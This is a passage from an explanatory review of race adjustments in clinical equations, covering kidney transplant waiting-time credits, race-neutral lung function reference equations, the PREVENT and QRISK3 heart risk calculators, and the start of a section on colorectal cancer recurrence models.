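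Neither study shows that the policy has saved lives so far. Lyden and colleagues found that deaths on the waiting list were falling, with no apparent difference between Black and other candidates. OPTN had noted the same thing in its first monitoring report and cautioned that the fall might be unrelated to the policy. Most people with a credit were still waiting when Lyden and colleagues did their analysis, so it was too early to expect much effect on deaths.

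Fewer than one in three Black candidates received a credit, according to the Philadelphia Inquirer. The published totals would give 37%, so the two figures must count candidates differently. Jesse Schold, a transplant researcher at the University of Colorado, found that 32% of Black listings received a credit in the first year, with wide variation between hospitals (Glasgow, 2026, *A Race-Inclusive Policy Kept Many Black Patients Off the Kidney Transplant Waiting List*).

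Some of these candidates were never eligible, because the race term had not delayed them. Others may have been eligible but couldn't prove it. *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation*, a study of one hospital's list in April 2024, found that 274 Black patients were eligible for a credit and 109 received one. Another 104 lacked the laboratory records, and the remaining 61 had already had a transplant, left the list or died. The missing records were often years old and in another health system, and some hospitals had more staff to look for them than others.

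Schold suggests that patients with better access to care also have more old blood tests on file. If so, Black patients with a regular doctor received the credit more often than those without one, though those without one probably lost more time overall. Some people first learn that they have kidney disease when they need emergency dialysis, so they have no earlier result to submit. Pranav Garimella, chief medical officer of the American Kidney Fund, told HCPLive that the policy helps patients who reach the list, but that reaching it is still the hard part, for Black patients and for others.

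## Lung function tests without race

The argument over the kidney equations was about how to estimate kidney function from creatinine, which is only an indirect sign of it. Spirometry, the standard lung function test, measures lung volume directly. The patient breathes in as deeply as possible and blows out hard into a machine, which records the total volume of air exhaled, called the forced vital capacity (FVC), and the volume exhaled in the first second, called FEV1. Doctors accept these measurements but disagree about which volumes to call normal.

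### Comparing one breath with a healthy one

A lung volume that is healthy in a short old woman could be a sign of serious disease in a tall young man, whose lungs should be bigger. Laboratories therefore use a reference equation, fitted to measurements from healthy non-smokers, to predict the volume expected for a patient's age, sex, height and, in many versions, race. Doctors express the result as a percentage of the predicted volume, or as a z score, the number of standard deviations between the result and the prediction. The usual lower limit of normal is the 5th percentile of healthy people, so one healthy person in twenty falls below it.

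A low ratio of FEV1 to FVC means air leaves the lungs slowly, as it does in asthma and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD). Doctors call this obstruction. If the ratio is normal but either volume is low, the impairment is nonobstructive. It can come from stiff lungs, weak muscles or early obstruction, so it often leads to more tests. The choice of equation matters most for this category, because a race adjustment lowers both expected volumes by similar proportions and leaves their ratio almost unchanged.

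Race-aware reference equations predict smaller healthy lungs for Black patients than for white patients of the same age, sex and height, so the same measurement looks healthier in a Black patient. Researchers could test the race adjustment for kidney function by measuring GFR, but there is no equivalent test for lungs. Adibi and Sadatsafavi (2026), in *What Medicine Taught Us About Fairness and What It Missed*, point out that a reference equation predicts the lung volume a sick patient would have had in good health, which nobody can observe. Measuring healthy volunteers doesn't solve this problem, because polluted air, dusty work or a poor childhood may have made their lungs smaller too. An equation fitted to them could match their measurements perfectly and still count the damage as normal.

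### Four equations and their average

Laboratories that adjusted for race used to multiply the expected lung volume by a fixed factor, which *Research race-specific reference values and lung function impairment, breathlessness and prognosis* (Ekström and Mannino, 2022) gives as 0.88 for Black patients and 0.94 for Asian patients. An influential 1974 study of asbestos workers attributed Black men's smaller lungs to body build. According to *Reform and Remedy for Imprecision and Inequity* (Khazanchi, Stanojevic and colleagues, 2025), the study concluded that social and economic factors "may be unimportant". In a 1990 survey of 181 American and Canadian laboratories, 53% made no correction for race. The American Thoracic Society (ATS) and its European counterpart began recommending race-specific equations only in 2005.

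The Global Lung Function Initiative (GLI), an international group, pooled data from many laboratories to produce the equations that became standard. GLI 2012 has separate equations for white, Black, Northeast Asian and Southeast Asian people, and an average for everybody else. Laboratories generally use the white equation for Hispanic patients. Predicted volumes are 10–15% lower for a Black patient than for a white patient.

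GLI Global followed in 2022 as a single equation from the same data. Its developers weighted the data so that each of the four groups counts equally, however many people it contributed. In April 2023 the ATS recommended it for all patients. It is race-unaware in that nobody has to enter a race, but Boas, Tan and Ren (2025), in *Pediatric Pulmonology Year in Review 2024*, stress that the equation is still a composite of race-specific ones.

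### Similar accuracy, different diagnoses

James Diao and colleagues published the main comparison of the race-based GLI 2012 and race-neutral GLI Global equations in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2024. They used spirometry from 369,077 people in American and British health studies and on the American lung transplant list. They compared how well each equation's z scores ranked people by eleven outcomes, including breathlessness, hospital admission, new COPD and death. The differences in c statistic ranged from −0.008 to 0.011. For breathlessness on exertion, the c statistic was 0.634 with GLI 2012 and 0.632 with GLI Global.

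They then projected how the switch would affect the 249 million Americans aged 6 to 79 who could complete a good test. About 12.5 million would gain or lose a finding of impaired breathing. Findings of nonobstructive impairment would rise by 141% among Black people and fall by 69% among white people. The table gives the net changes.

| Projected net change with GLI Global | Black people | White people |
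| --- | --- | --- |
| Nonobstructive impairment | +2.34 million | −5.37 million |
| Moderate to severe COPD | +428,000 | −1.10 million |
| Moderate to severe rating for work-related impairment | +638,000 | −938,000 |
| Disqualified from firefighting | +754,000 | −1.27 million |
| Veterans' disability pay per year | +$1.10 billion | −$0.52 billion |

The firefighting figures cover any adult who has worked with dust or fumes, most of whom will never apply to a fire department. The United States has about a million active firefighters. The percentages are probably more reliable than the totals.

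The two equations can have similar c statistics and still disagree about millions of diagnoses, because the c statistic depends only on the order of patients' scores. Lowering every Black patient's score by a similar amount leaves their order almost the same but pushes many of them below the limit of normal. Diao and colleagues found that, at the usual limit and for most outcomes, GLI Global flagged more of the Black participants who later had the outcome and more of those who did not. Among white and Hispanic participants, it flagged fewer of both. In the British data, where 95% of participants were white, a change that mostly affects other groups could hardly have altered the overall c statistic.

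Adibi and Sadatsafavi show that these accuracy figures are a poor way to judge a reference equation. They tested a deliberately unrealistic equation that predicts the same FEV1 for everybody, whatever their age, sex or height. Among Americans with a history of smoking, lung disease or symptoms, it predicted death within ten years much better (0.787) than GLI Global (0.640) or GLI 2012 (0.604). This is probably because lung volume falls with age and older people are more likely to die within ten years. A score that doesn't correct for age therefore partly measures age, which helps predict deaths but is useless for deciding whether an 80-year-old's lungs are healthy for that age.

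### One man under two equations

A hypothetical Black veteran wants to become a firefighter. His FEV1 is 2.6 litres, his FEV1/FVC ratio is 0.80, and he has never had asthma. Suppose GLI 2012 predicts an FEV1 of 3.4 litres for him and 4.0 litres for a white man of his age and height, while GLI Global predicts 3.77 litres for both. His FEV1 is then 76% of predicted under GLI 2012 and 69% under GLI Global.

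Under the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) schedule that Diao and colleagues applied, his disability rating rises from 10% to 30%, an increase worth about $4,110 a year at 2023 rates. He also loses his job, because the firefighting standard they used disqualifies anyone with an FEV1 below 70% of predicted. If he later develops lung cancer, a surgeon who sees the lower figure may decide that he could not cope with losing part of a lung. In a 2023 experiment by Bonner and colleagues, surgeons were less likely to recommend such an operation for Black patients when they read results from a race-unaware equation. Not operating could deny him a cure, or it could spare him a dangerous operation if the old figure overstated his lung function.

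For a white man with the same ratio and an FEV1 of 2.75 litres, FEV1 instead rises from 69% to 73% of the predicted value. He can now join the fire department, and his disability rating falls from 30% to 10%.

The Black veteran could be denied a job under one equation and receive less disability compensation under the other. Khazanchi and colleagues report that, as of July 2025, rules at the VA and two federal workplace safety agencies still required race-based equations in certain programmes. A fire department's clinic that follows the ATS could turn him away at 69% of predicted lung function, while a VA office puts him at 76%. The choice of equation no longer affects a patient's priority on the transplant list, because the score in use since 2023 leaves out spirometry. Under the 2020 rules, switching to GLI Global would have moved Asian and Black candidates up by an average of 21 places.

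### What laboratories have seen

Two hospital studies have since checked the projections against real patients. In *Adopting Global Lung Function Initiative Reference Equations Alters Pulmonary Function Testing Interpretation*, Russell, Han and colleagues (2026) recalculated test results for 7,877 patients at Grady Memorial Hospital in Atlanta, 89% of them Black. With GLI Global, the share of Black patients with an abnormal FVC rose from 32.4% to 48.4%, and none moved from abnormal to normal. Among white patients, the share fell from 38.0% to 26.1%.

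Total lung capacity, which laboratories measure with a different test, changed much more. The share of Black patients with a low result rose from 6.7% to 40.8%. Grady had been using a 1964 equation for men, fitted to volunteers many of whom smoked, and had cut the expected volume for Black patients by a further 12%. It replaced this with a GLI equation based only on data from white people. The rise therefore has little to do with GLI Global. Part of the Grady result reflects dropping a race adjustment and applying the white standard to everyone, which is a bigger change than averaging.

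Neither the projections nor the Grady data can show whether the newly abnormal patients are ill. Darshali Vyas, who led the 2020 article that set off the wider debate, tried to find out with colleagues using repeated tests from 24,662 patients at Massachusetts General Hospital. In *Lung Function Trajectory Using Race-Specific vs Race-Neutral Global Lung Function Initiative Coefficients* (Vyas, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), switching to the race-neutral coefficients moved 19.2% of Black patients from normal to abnormal on FEV1 or FVC, and 15.0% of white patients from abnormal to normal.

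If the newly abnormal Black patients had hidden disease, their lung function should have declined faster than that of patients who stayed normal. Their FEV1 fell by 2.06% a year, compared with 1.59% in Black patients who were normal under both equations and 1.89% in those who were abnormal under both, which fits that prediction. But only 110 Black patients changed category on FEV1, the confidence interval for their decline runs from 0.64% to 3.47%, and the difference from the normal group was far from significant (p = 0.56). On FVC, the newly abnormal patients declined at about the same rate as the normal ones. Vyas and her colleagues call the findings preliminary but suggest that the new categories are accurate, which these data are too noisy to support.

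Laboratories have been uneven in adopting race-neutral equations. Brems, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2026), in *Current Practices and Preferences Regarding Race and Spirometry Interpretation*, surveyed 66 lung specialists in 2024, nearly all at academic hospitals. Of these, 54% said their laboratory had already dropped race, and only 9% wanted to keep using race-specific equations alone. The VA paused its switch after about 30% of its laboratories had made it. The public may be more inclined to keep race-specific equations. In a survey of 994 adults in 43 countries that Adibi and Sadatsafavi describe, 40.0% preferred the race-specific GLI 2012 equations and 28.2% preferred the race-neutral GLI Global equations.

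### What race stood in for

Body shape is the obvious possible explanation for racial differences in lung function. Lungs sit in the trunk, and Black Americans on average have shorter trunks and longer legs than white Americans of the same standing height. *Disentangling Proxies of Demographic Adjustments in Clinical Equations* (Shah, Diao and colleagues, 2025) tested this and other explanations in 159,893 healthy adults aged 40 to 80, most of them British. After adjustment for age and sex, Black participants' forced vital capacity (FVC) was 871 millilitres lower than white participants' in the British data and 687 millilitres lower in the American data.

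Shah and colleagues added one measurement at a time and recorded how much the racial gaps in lung function shrank. Standing height, the only body measurement in the standard equations, explained 17% of the gap between Black and white participants in the British data and 5% in the American data. It explained 60% of the gap between Asian and white Americans and more than all of the gap for Hispanic Americans. Sitting height, which tracks the length of the trunk, explained a further 8% of the Black–white gap in Britain and 26% in the United States. With both heights included, at least two-thirds of the Black–white gap remained in each country.

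Measured exposures to smoke, dust, fumes and fine particles explained almost none of the gap, although people with more exposure did have smaller lung volumes. This is limited evidence against an environmental cause, because the data describe adults' recent circumstances and lungs do most of their growing in childhood. Poor nutrition or illness in childhood can also affect how tall a person grows, so some of the gap that sitting height explains may reflect deprivation. *Longitudinal Lung Function Growth of Mexican Children Compared with International Studies* (2013) reports that children in Mexico had larger volumes than Mexican-American children, even after adjustment for height, weight and sitting height. Ancestry or build cannot easily explain that difference, which hints at an environmental cause.

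Specialists still disagree about what this evidence means. Cooper and Stanojevic (2024), in *Is lung function in a race against time?*, attribute the differences between populations to lifetime exposures. *Reply to Cooper and Stanojevic* warns that ignoring race may discard clinically useful information about shared physiology. Most of the difference between populations remains unexplained, so neither side can rule out the other's view.

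Shah and colleagues also built a replacement equation using sitting height and waist circumference. Compared with GLI Global, it cut the average error for Black participants by 13% in the British data and 24% in the American data. Adding race to the new equation cut the error by only a further 0.9% for Black Americans, but by 40% for Black Britons. Race terms fitted in Britain made predictions worse for Asian and Hispanic Americans, presumably because the same categories cover different people in the two countries.

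Sitting height looks like a sensible addition to the equation, and measuring it takes only a stool and a tape measure. Waist circumference is more doubtful. People with larger waists tend to have smaller lung volumes, so including waist size lowers the volume doctors expect from a heavier patient. If the extra weight makes breathing difficult, the equation will treat the problem as normal. Critics raised the same objection to including race.

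### Whether an average is neutral

GLI Global's developers describe it as making no assumption about how much of the racial gap comes from social conditions. Adibi and Sadatsafavi argue that any single equation makes one, and they calculate it for each group:

φ = (GLI Global − GLI 2012 for the group) / (GLI 2012 for white people − GLI 2012 for the group)

The terms are predicted volumes for a person of the same age, sex and height. If φ is 0, the whole gap counts as healthy variation. If φ is 1, everyone is compared with the white standard and the whole gap counts as damage. For Black Americans φ is 0.62, so in the example above 3.77 litres is 62% of the way from 3.4 to 4.0 litres. For Asian Americans φ is 0.39.

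An earlier analysis that Adibi and Sadatsafavi cite attributed 26.3% of the gap in FEV1 between Black and white Americans to social determinants, and 6.6% of the gap for Asian Americans. By those figures, GLI Global overcorrects. The 26.3% is probably too low because surveys miss most of a person's childhood, which also weakens the exposure results. But nobody chose 62% based on evidence. An equal average of the Black and white equations alone would have given about 50%. The figure depends on which four groups the GLI defined, and the GLI later declared one of those categories outdated. In some of the original studies, investigators had assigned a single race to everyone at a site. The developers reply that the weights have little effect on the results, which may be true but doesn't justify the choice of groups.

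Studies of survival point to a φ nearer 1. Burney and Hooper found in 2012 that Black and white Americans with the same FVC in litres had the same risk of death, but a Black patient has a higher risk than a white patient with the same race-specific score. This is the best argument for the change, since doctors want a score to indicate the same risk for every patient. It doesn't prove that the smaller volumes result from damage. Small lungs might be risky even if a person was always going to have them, and Black Americans die earlier for many reasons unrelated to their lungs.

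Computer scientists call this property sufficiency, meaning that people with the same score have the same risk, whatever their race. Independence means that scores follow the same distribution in every race. GLI 2012 z scores are roughly independent of race because each group has its own standard. GLI Global leaves race out of the equation, so the distribution of its z scores differs by race. No score can have both properties when the groups' average risks differ, because groups with the same distribution of scores and the same risk at each score would have the same average risk.

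Adibi and Sadatsafavi suggest that sufficiency suits medical care and that independence may suit hiring. The American cotton dust rules of 1978 required a race adjustment so that employers could not use spirometry to turn away Black applicants. But the same adjustment hurts Black workers claiming compensation. In the 1990s, lawyers for the asbestos manufacturer Owens Corning argued that Black workers in Baltimore could not join a lawsuit because their lungs did not meet the race-specific criteria for impairment. A judge rejected the argument in 1999. A low score can bring a worker money or lose them a job, and one equation has to serve for both.

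Khazanchi and colleagues think the cut-offs are the deeper problem. The American Medical Association's guide to rating impairment, which most states use in some form, never gave evidence that a given percentage of predicted FEV1 matches a given loss of ability to work. In the 1974 study of asbestos workers, Black and white men needed the same breathing capacity to reach a standard level of exertion, so a test of whether someone can do the job would need no race term. The guide's editors agreed in July 2024 to adopt GLI Global, but a year later the change was still waiting for the next update. Khazanchi and colleagues suggest accepting the old equations for a limited time for workers whose ratings will fall. They also want doctors and agencies to encourage people the old equations under-rated to apply for a new rating, on the model of the waiting-time credit for kidney patients.

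## Heart disease risk calculators in the United States and Britain

Researchers can check a forecast of heart attacks by waiting to see who has one, but they cannot observe the lungs a sick patient would have had in good health. Doctors use heart disease forecasts to decide who should take a statin, a drug that lowers cholesterol, before any heart disease appears. In the United States, the forecasts usually cover atherosclerotic cardiovascular disease (ASCVD), meaning a heart attack, a stroke or death from blocked heart arteries. American guidelines adopted a race-aware calculator in 2013 and replaced it in 2025 and 2026 with a race-unaware one fitted to much newer data. Because both changes came together, the effects of the newer data are easy to mistake for effects of removing race.

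### Four equations become two

The American College of Cardiology and the American Heart Association published the older calculator, the Pooled Cohort Equations, in 2013. It has separate equations for Black women, white women, Black men and white men, all of this form:

risk = 1 − S^exp(L − M)

L is the sum of the patient's age, cholesterol, blood pressure, smoking, diabetes and blood-pressure treatment, each multiplied by a coefficient. M is the average L in the patient's group, and S is the chance that an average member of that group goes ten years without an event. The developers estimated S, M and the coefficients separately for each group, so there was no single race term to delete.

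According to *Race and Ethnicity in Cardiovascular Disease Risk Prediction for Multiethnic Populations*, the calculator's data came from 24,626 people, of whom 4,288 were Black. Doctors had to use the equations for white patients for everyone who was not Black, and these equations overestimated risk for Asian and Hispanic patients. The participants joined their studies between 1968 and 1990, when heart attacks were more common and few people took statins. By the 2020s the calculator was overestimating risk by 40–80%, according to *Changes in statin therapy eligibility under the 2026 versus 2018 dyslipidemia guidelines*.

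The American Heart Association introduced its replacement, PREVENT (Predicting Risk of cardiovascular disease EVENTs), in 2023. It has one set of equations for women and one for men, and adds kidney function and current statin use to the old inputs. It also predicts heart failure, and it estimates risk over 30 years as well as ten. Its developers fitted it to 3.28 million people whose records began between 1992 and 2017. About 9% were Black, a smaller share than in the old data but roughly seventy times as many people. Mean follow-up was 4.8 years, so the longer forecasts rest on data from fewer than 3.28 million people.

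The table shows results calculated from both calculators' published coefficients for a 60-year-old with a systolic blood pressure of 150, total cholesterol of 200, HDL ("good") cholesterol of 50 and a GFR of 90. The patient doesn't smoke, has no diabetes and takes no heart drugs.

| Ten-year ASCVD risk | Pooled Cohort Equations, if Black | Pooled Cohort Equations, if white | PREVENT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
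| Woman | 8.5% | 4.8% | 4.2% |
| Man | 10.8% | 11.2% | 5.7% |

Race made little difference to this man's estimate under the old calculator, and PREVENT roughly halves it whatever his race. The woman's estimate also halves if she is Black but hardly changes if she is white. For patients like these, men's estimates fall mostly because of the newer data, while a Black woman's falls mostly because PREVENT has no separate equation for Black women.

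### Accuracy for Black and white patients

PREVENT is more accurate than the old calculator, but the evidence does not suggest that removing race is the reason. LaShyra Nolen, a hospital doctor, implied that it was in Undark's *Medicine's Move Toward Race-Neutral Risk Assessments*, writing that "once race was removed from the equation, the science got more accurate".

Arnab Ghosh and colleagues tested the removal of race by itself. According to HealthDay's *Risk Prediction Equations for Atherosclerotic CVD Perform Similarly by Race*, they refitted the old calculator's variables to data from 11,638 Black and white adults, first with separate equations by race and then without. With separate equations, the c statistic was 0.71 for Black women, 0.77 for white women and 0.68 for both Black and white men. Neither removing race nor replacing it with social determinants substantively changed these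 figures, which do not measure calibration.

PREVENT's developers measured calibration by the slope of observed risk against predicted risk. A slope of 1 is ideal, and a slope above 1 means that predictions are too low. With the Pooled Cohort Equations, the slopes were 0.56 for Black adults and 0.52 for white adults, so actual risk was little more than half of what the calculator predicted. With PREVENT, they were 1.26 and 1.06, so it is better calibrated for both groups. But the gap between the groups is wider. The Black slope was about 8% higher than the white slope under the old calculator and is about 19% higher under the new one. Dropping race probably caused this widening, which is much smaller than the error that the newer data removed.

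Later validations of PREVENT mostly agree. *Performance of the American Heart Association's PREVENT risk score* (Mathew, Khan and colleagues, 2025) tested it in 2.5 million American veterans. Sadiya Khan, who led PREVENT's development, told Northwestern University that the study responded to concerns that a calculator without race might underestimate risk in people exposed to racism. The abstract describes calibration slopes as similar across racial groups, but the slope was 1.29 for Black veterans and 1.09 overall. In California, *Performance of the American Heart Association's PREVENT Equations* (Yan, Bacong and colleagues, 2025) found that PREVENT outperformed the old calculator for ASCVD in every racial and ethnic group among 361,778 patients.

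A calculator's accuracy can depend as much on the hospital system as on the patient's race. When four systems tested PREVENT, its predictions were close to the observed rate at Penn but too low at Mass General Brigham, Mount Sinai and Vanderbilt, according to the American College of Cardiology's *How Well Does the PREVENT Model Predict 10-Year ASCVD Risk* (2025). The underestimate was larger among women at two of the systems and among men at a third. Patients in hospital records are usually sicker than research volunteers, which may explain some of the underestimation.

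At Duke University's hospitals, PREVENT underestimated risk for Black patients, patients from poor neighbourhoods and those on Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes. Chuan Hong and colleagues tried adding race and social determinants to the model there, but this made little difference. The result is evidence against blaming the underestimate on the missing race input, but it is inconclusive because many of the records were incomplete. According to AJMC's *PREVENT Equations Show Strong CVD Risk Prediction in EHR Data* (2026), the researchers filled the gaps with the median for patients of the same race and sex, which made calibration worse.

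In *Heterogeneous competing causes of death and transportability of the PREVENT equations*, Harris, Bilker and Hennessy (2026) suggest that the fault lies in how PREVENT treats other causes of death. Someone who dies of cancer or an overdose can't go on to have a heart attack, so PREVENT estimates the rate of such deaths and allows for it. But it treats them as a single category, with the mix of causes found in its development data. Harris and colleagues argue that this makes PREVENT underestimate heart risk in groups with many deaths from overdose, suicide and injury, including Black patients and veterans.

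The direction of that error is less obvious than they suggest, because if more people die of other causes than PREVENT expects, fewer survive to have a heart attack, which by itself would make its estimates too high. Their second point is stronger. The Duke researchers measured observed risk with the Kaplan–Meier method, which treats people who died of something else as if they could still have a heart attack later. This inflates the observed rate, especially in groups with the most deaths from other causes, so some of the underestimate at Duke may not be real. The same problem can't explain the veterans' results, because that study used a method that accounts for deaths from other causes.

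### What the deprivation index adds

PREVENT can optionally include the Social Deprivation Index, which is meant to capture some of what race had been a proxy for. The index scores a patient's ZIP code on seven measures: poverty, schooling, employment, home ownership, overcrowding, single-parent households and access to a car. *PREVENT and PCE Models for Estimating ASCVD Risk Stratified by Statin Exposure* describes the index as replacing race. That overstates its role, because the basic version of PREVENT works without it and the 2026 guideline treats it as a refinement to use when it is available.

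The index adds little to PREVENT's ability to rank patients by risk. When PREVENT's developers added it together with two laboratory tests, the c statistic rose by 0.004 for women and 0.005 for men. The index also can't do much to close the gap between Black and white patients. PREVENT sorts ZIP codes into three bands of deprivation, and a woman's estimate is only about a quarter higher in the most deprived band than in the least. Closing a 19% gap would require nearly all Black patients to live in the most deprived ZIP codes and nearly all white patients to live in the least deprived. *Impact of PREVENT Cardiovascular Risk Equations on Statin Eligibility*, a study of 50,123 primary care patients at Vanderbilt, also found that the index only partly offsets the larger fall in Black patients' estimates.

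A neighbourhood score is also a poor guide to a person's own circumstances. Xia, An and colleagues (2024), in *Cardiovascular Risk Associated With Social Determinants of Health*, compared neighbourhood and personal measures in 26,316 adults, 43% of them Black. They used Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two measures agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.18 for education, 0.21 for income and 0.01 for unemployment. Adding neighbourhood measures to the Pooled Cohort Equations did not improve the ranking of patients by risk. Adding both personal and neighbourhood measures raised the c statistic for Black participants by 0.005.

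Researchers often can't use the index because their data have no ZIP codes. Xia and colleagues had to use a different one. *Prognostic value of PREVENT, PCE, and social determinants of health* (Downie, Joo and colleagues, 2026) also lacked ZIP codes for its 1,998 adults in Baltimore and tested personal circumstances instead. Unemployed participants were 3.4 times as likely to die of cardiovascular disease as employed participants with the same PREVENT estimate, but adding unemployment to the model ranked participants by risk only slightly better. Only 55 participants died of cardiovascular disease, and about half of the unemployed said they were out of work because of disability or poor health, so unemployment was partly a measure of illness. Clinics usually have patients' addresses, so their obstacle is more likely to be software that doesn't look up the index automatically.

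### Who qualifies for statins and blood-pressure drugs

The lower estimates mattered because the guidelines had fixed treatment thresholds. In 2024, Diao, Shi and colleagues, in *Projected Changes in Statin and Antihypertensive Therapy Eligibility*, used health survey data from 7,765 adults to calculate the effect of switching to PREVENT without changing the thresholds. The average risk estimate for people aged 40 to 79 fell from 9.0% to 4.6%. The number of Americans taking or recommended a statin would fall from 81.8 million to 67.5 million, and the number taking or recommended blood-pressure drugs from 75.3 million to 72.7 million.

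Statin eligibility fell by 9.9 percentage points among Black adults and 8.0 points among white adults, while eligibility for blood-pressure drugs fell by 2.0 and 1.4 points, respectively. The survey data suggest that removing race from the equations does not explain the whole difference. The drop in statin eligibility was larger for Black adults mostly because a larger share of them had qualified only because of their predicted risk. About 76% of Black adults and 74% of white adults in this group lost eligibility. Two-thirds of the group were men, for whom the old equations may have differed less by race, as in the example above.

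The study estimated that the fall in eligibility would also have led to 107,000 more heart attacks and strokes over ten years. For statins alone, it estimated 77,000 more among the 5.78 million people who would no longer take the drug, or one for every 75 people. About 58,000 fewer people would develop diabetes, a known side effect of statins. Whether 75 people should take a pill for ten years to prevent one heart attack or stroke is a choice about the treatment threshold, which a better calculator can't settle. When the old calculator predicted 7.5%, the true risk was often nearer 4%, so keeping the 7.5% threshold with an accurate calculator would have made treatment harder to get.

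The guideline committees lowered their thresholds. The 2025 blood-pressure guideline recommends drugs for people with mildly raised pressure (130–139 over 80–89) if their ten-year cardiovascular risk on PREVENT is at least 7.5%, down from 10% on the Pooled Cohort Equations. The cholesterol guideline of March 2026 classes a ten-year ASCVD risk of 3% to 5% as borderline, 5% to 10% as intermediate and 10% or more as high, according to Guideline Central's *AHA GUIDELINES Bundle (free trial)* (2026). The guideline gives three reasons for the lower figures: PREVENT's estimates are 40–50% below the old ones, a 3% threshold on PREVENT leads about as many adults to consider a statin as 5% did on the old calculator, and in trials statins did more good than harm at risks as low as 3%. It also allows statins for people aged 30 to 59 whose 30-year risk is at least 10%.

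Diao, Buckley and colleagues (2026) separated the effects of these changes in *Statin Recommendations among US Adults with the 2026 Dyslipidemia Guidelines*, but did not test the removal of race by itself. American guidelines use class 1 for treatments doctors should offer and class 2 for weaker recommendations. At class 1, switching calculators removed 10.4 million people and lowering the threshold from 7.5% to 5% added 7.4 million, a net loss of 3.0 million. At class 2, the number taking or recommended a statin rose by 20.8 million, to 59% of adults aged 30 to 79, mainly because of the 30-year rule. Patient Care Online (2026) reports another estimate of the increase, also about 21 million, most of them people with a ten-year risk below 3%.

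The lower threshold compensates for lower estimates in general, but not for a change that affects one group more than others. At class 1, eligibility fell by 4.3 percentage points among Black adults and 1.5 among white adults. At class 2, it rose by 6.2 points among Black adults and 12.5 among white adults. Diao, Buckley and colleagues think the removal of the race coefficient is the likely reason for these differences. It probably explains much of the class 1 difference. The class 2 figures are harder to interpret because more Black adults were already eligible, leaving fewer to add.

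Under the old guideline, for example, the 60-year-old woman in the table had a class 1 recommendation for a statin if she was Black and none if she was white. With an estimate of 4.2%, she now has only a class 2 recommendation, whatever her race, and she is too old for the 30-year rule. The man keeps his class 1 recommendation because his estimate of 5.7% is above the new threshold. The woman's doctor can still offer a statin, or order a scan for calcium in the heart's arteries to help decide, but this takes more effort than following a firm recommendation. Black adults already receive recommended statins less often than white adults at the same level of risk, so weaker advice could widen the gap.

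### Why Britain kept ethnicity and postcode

British doctors use QRISK, a family of calculators built from the records of general practices in England. The first version, in 2007, included a deprivation score, and the second added ethnicity a year later. NICE recommends the current version, QRISK3, and advises doctors to offer a statin when the ten-year risk is 10% or more. Like PREVENT, QRISK3 includes kidney disease, but it also includes several conditions that PREVENT leaves out, such as severe mental illness and rheumatoid arthritis.

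Britain had previously used scores from Framingham, a mostly white town in Massachusetts. QRISK's developers found that these overestimated risk for the population as a whole but missed much of the extra risk among South Asian people and the poor. They argued that leaving out ethnicity and deprivation would direct treatment away from those who needed it most. *Use of social deprivation status in primary prevention cardiovascular risk scores* defends ASSIGN, a Scottish score that includes deprivation, arguing that omitting it may widen the gap between rich and poor. Australia made the inclusion of ethnicity and deprivation measures one of its eight criteria for choosing a new equation, according to *Evidence supporting the choice of a new cardiovascular risk equation for Australia*. The Pooled Cohort Equations met only half of that criterion because they included race but not deprivation.

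QRISK3 multiplies a patient's rate of heart attacks and strokes by a factor for their ethnic group. The published code gives these factors, relative to white patients with the same other inputs:

| Ethnic group | Women | Men |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Indian | 1.32 | 1.32 |
| Pakistani | 1.76 | 1.61 |
| Bangladeshi | 1.34 | 1.70 |
| Black Caribbean | 0.84 | 0.70 |
| Black African | 0.67 | 0.67 |

The British calculator lowers the estimated risk for Black women, whereas the Pooled Cohort Equations raised it for the Black woman in the earlier example. Black people in Britain and the United States have different migration histories and living conditions, and the category "Black" seems to stand for different things in the two countries, as it did in the lung function data.

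Even QRISK3's adjustment may be too small for South Asian patients. In 2021, Aniruddh Patel and colleagues compared about 8,000 South Asian participants with 449,000 white European participants in UK Biobank, a large volunteer study. Over about eleven years, 6.8% of the South Asian participants and 4.4% of the Europeans developed ASCVD, although QRISK3 had predicted nearly the same average risk for both. Biobank volunteers are healthier than the general population, so the study is a poor test of the absolute figures but better evidence on the difference between the groups.

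PREVENT makes no adjustment for South Asian patients, and *Are Current Lipid Guidelines Adequate for South Asian Patients?*, a 2026 review, warns that it may underestimate their risk. PREVENT has now been validated in South Asian patients, although the review states that it has not. *PREVENT Equation Performance in Asian and Native Hawaiian and Other Pacific Islander Groups* includes 9,793 South Asian adults in the United States, for whom PREVENT predicted 1.08 times as many cardiovascular events as occurred. The ratio was 1.29 for Chinese adults, 1.39 for Korean adults and 0.84 for white adults. South Asian Americans may differ from British South Asians because American immigration rules favour people with degrees, who tend to be healthier.

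American practice still takes ethnicity into account. The 2026 guideline lists South Asian ancestry as a "risk enhancer", a reason for a doctor to consider treating someone whose estimate is near a threshold. The calculator no longer requires each patient's race, but each doctor now decides how much weight to give South Asian ancestry.

Britain's deprivation score has a practical advantage over the American one. A full British postcode covers about fifteen addresses, and QRISK's software uses it to find the deprivation score of a small surrounding area. The American score is based on ZIP codes, which can each contain tens of thousands of people, rich and poor. British general practices already hold every patient's postcode, so the software can fill in the score automatically.

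The British factors lower the risk estimates for Black patients, which carries the risk described earlier for such scores. The outcome QRISK predicts includes angina and minor strokes, which are recorded only if a patient seeks help and a doctor makes the diagnosis. If Black patients with these conditions are diagnosed less often, the factors of 0.67 to 0.84 will be too low. Heart attacks and deaths are harder to miss, so refitting the factors to those outcomes alone would be a useful check.

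## Colorectal cancer models with and without race

PREVENT's developers dropped race and brought in newer data at the same time. Two research groups working on colorectal cancer isolated the effect of race by fitting models with and without it to the same patients. Both concluded that leaving race out makes estimates worse for minority patients, but for different reasons. In one study, risk differed between racial groups in ways the other inputs did not capture. In the other, one input was less informative for Black people than for white people.

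### Predicting whether a cancer will return

After a surgeon removes a colorectal tumour, the patient has regular scans, blood tests and colonoscopies to catch recurrence early. Doctors would like to test high-risk patients often and others less. In *Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence*, Khor, Haupt and colleagues (2023) built models to predict recurrence from the records of 4,230 patients. All had surgery between 2008 and 2013 at Kaiser Permanente Southern California, a health system that insures and treats its own members. The group included 2,249 white, 937 Hispanic, 554 Black and 490 Asian, Hawaiian or Pacific Islander patients.

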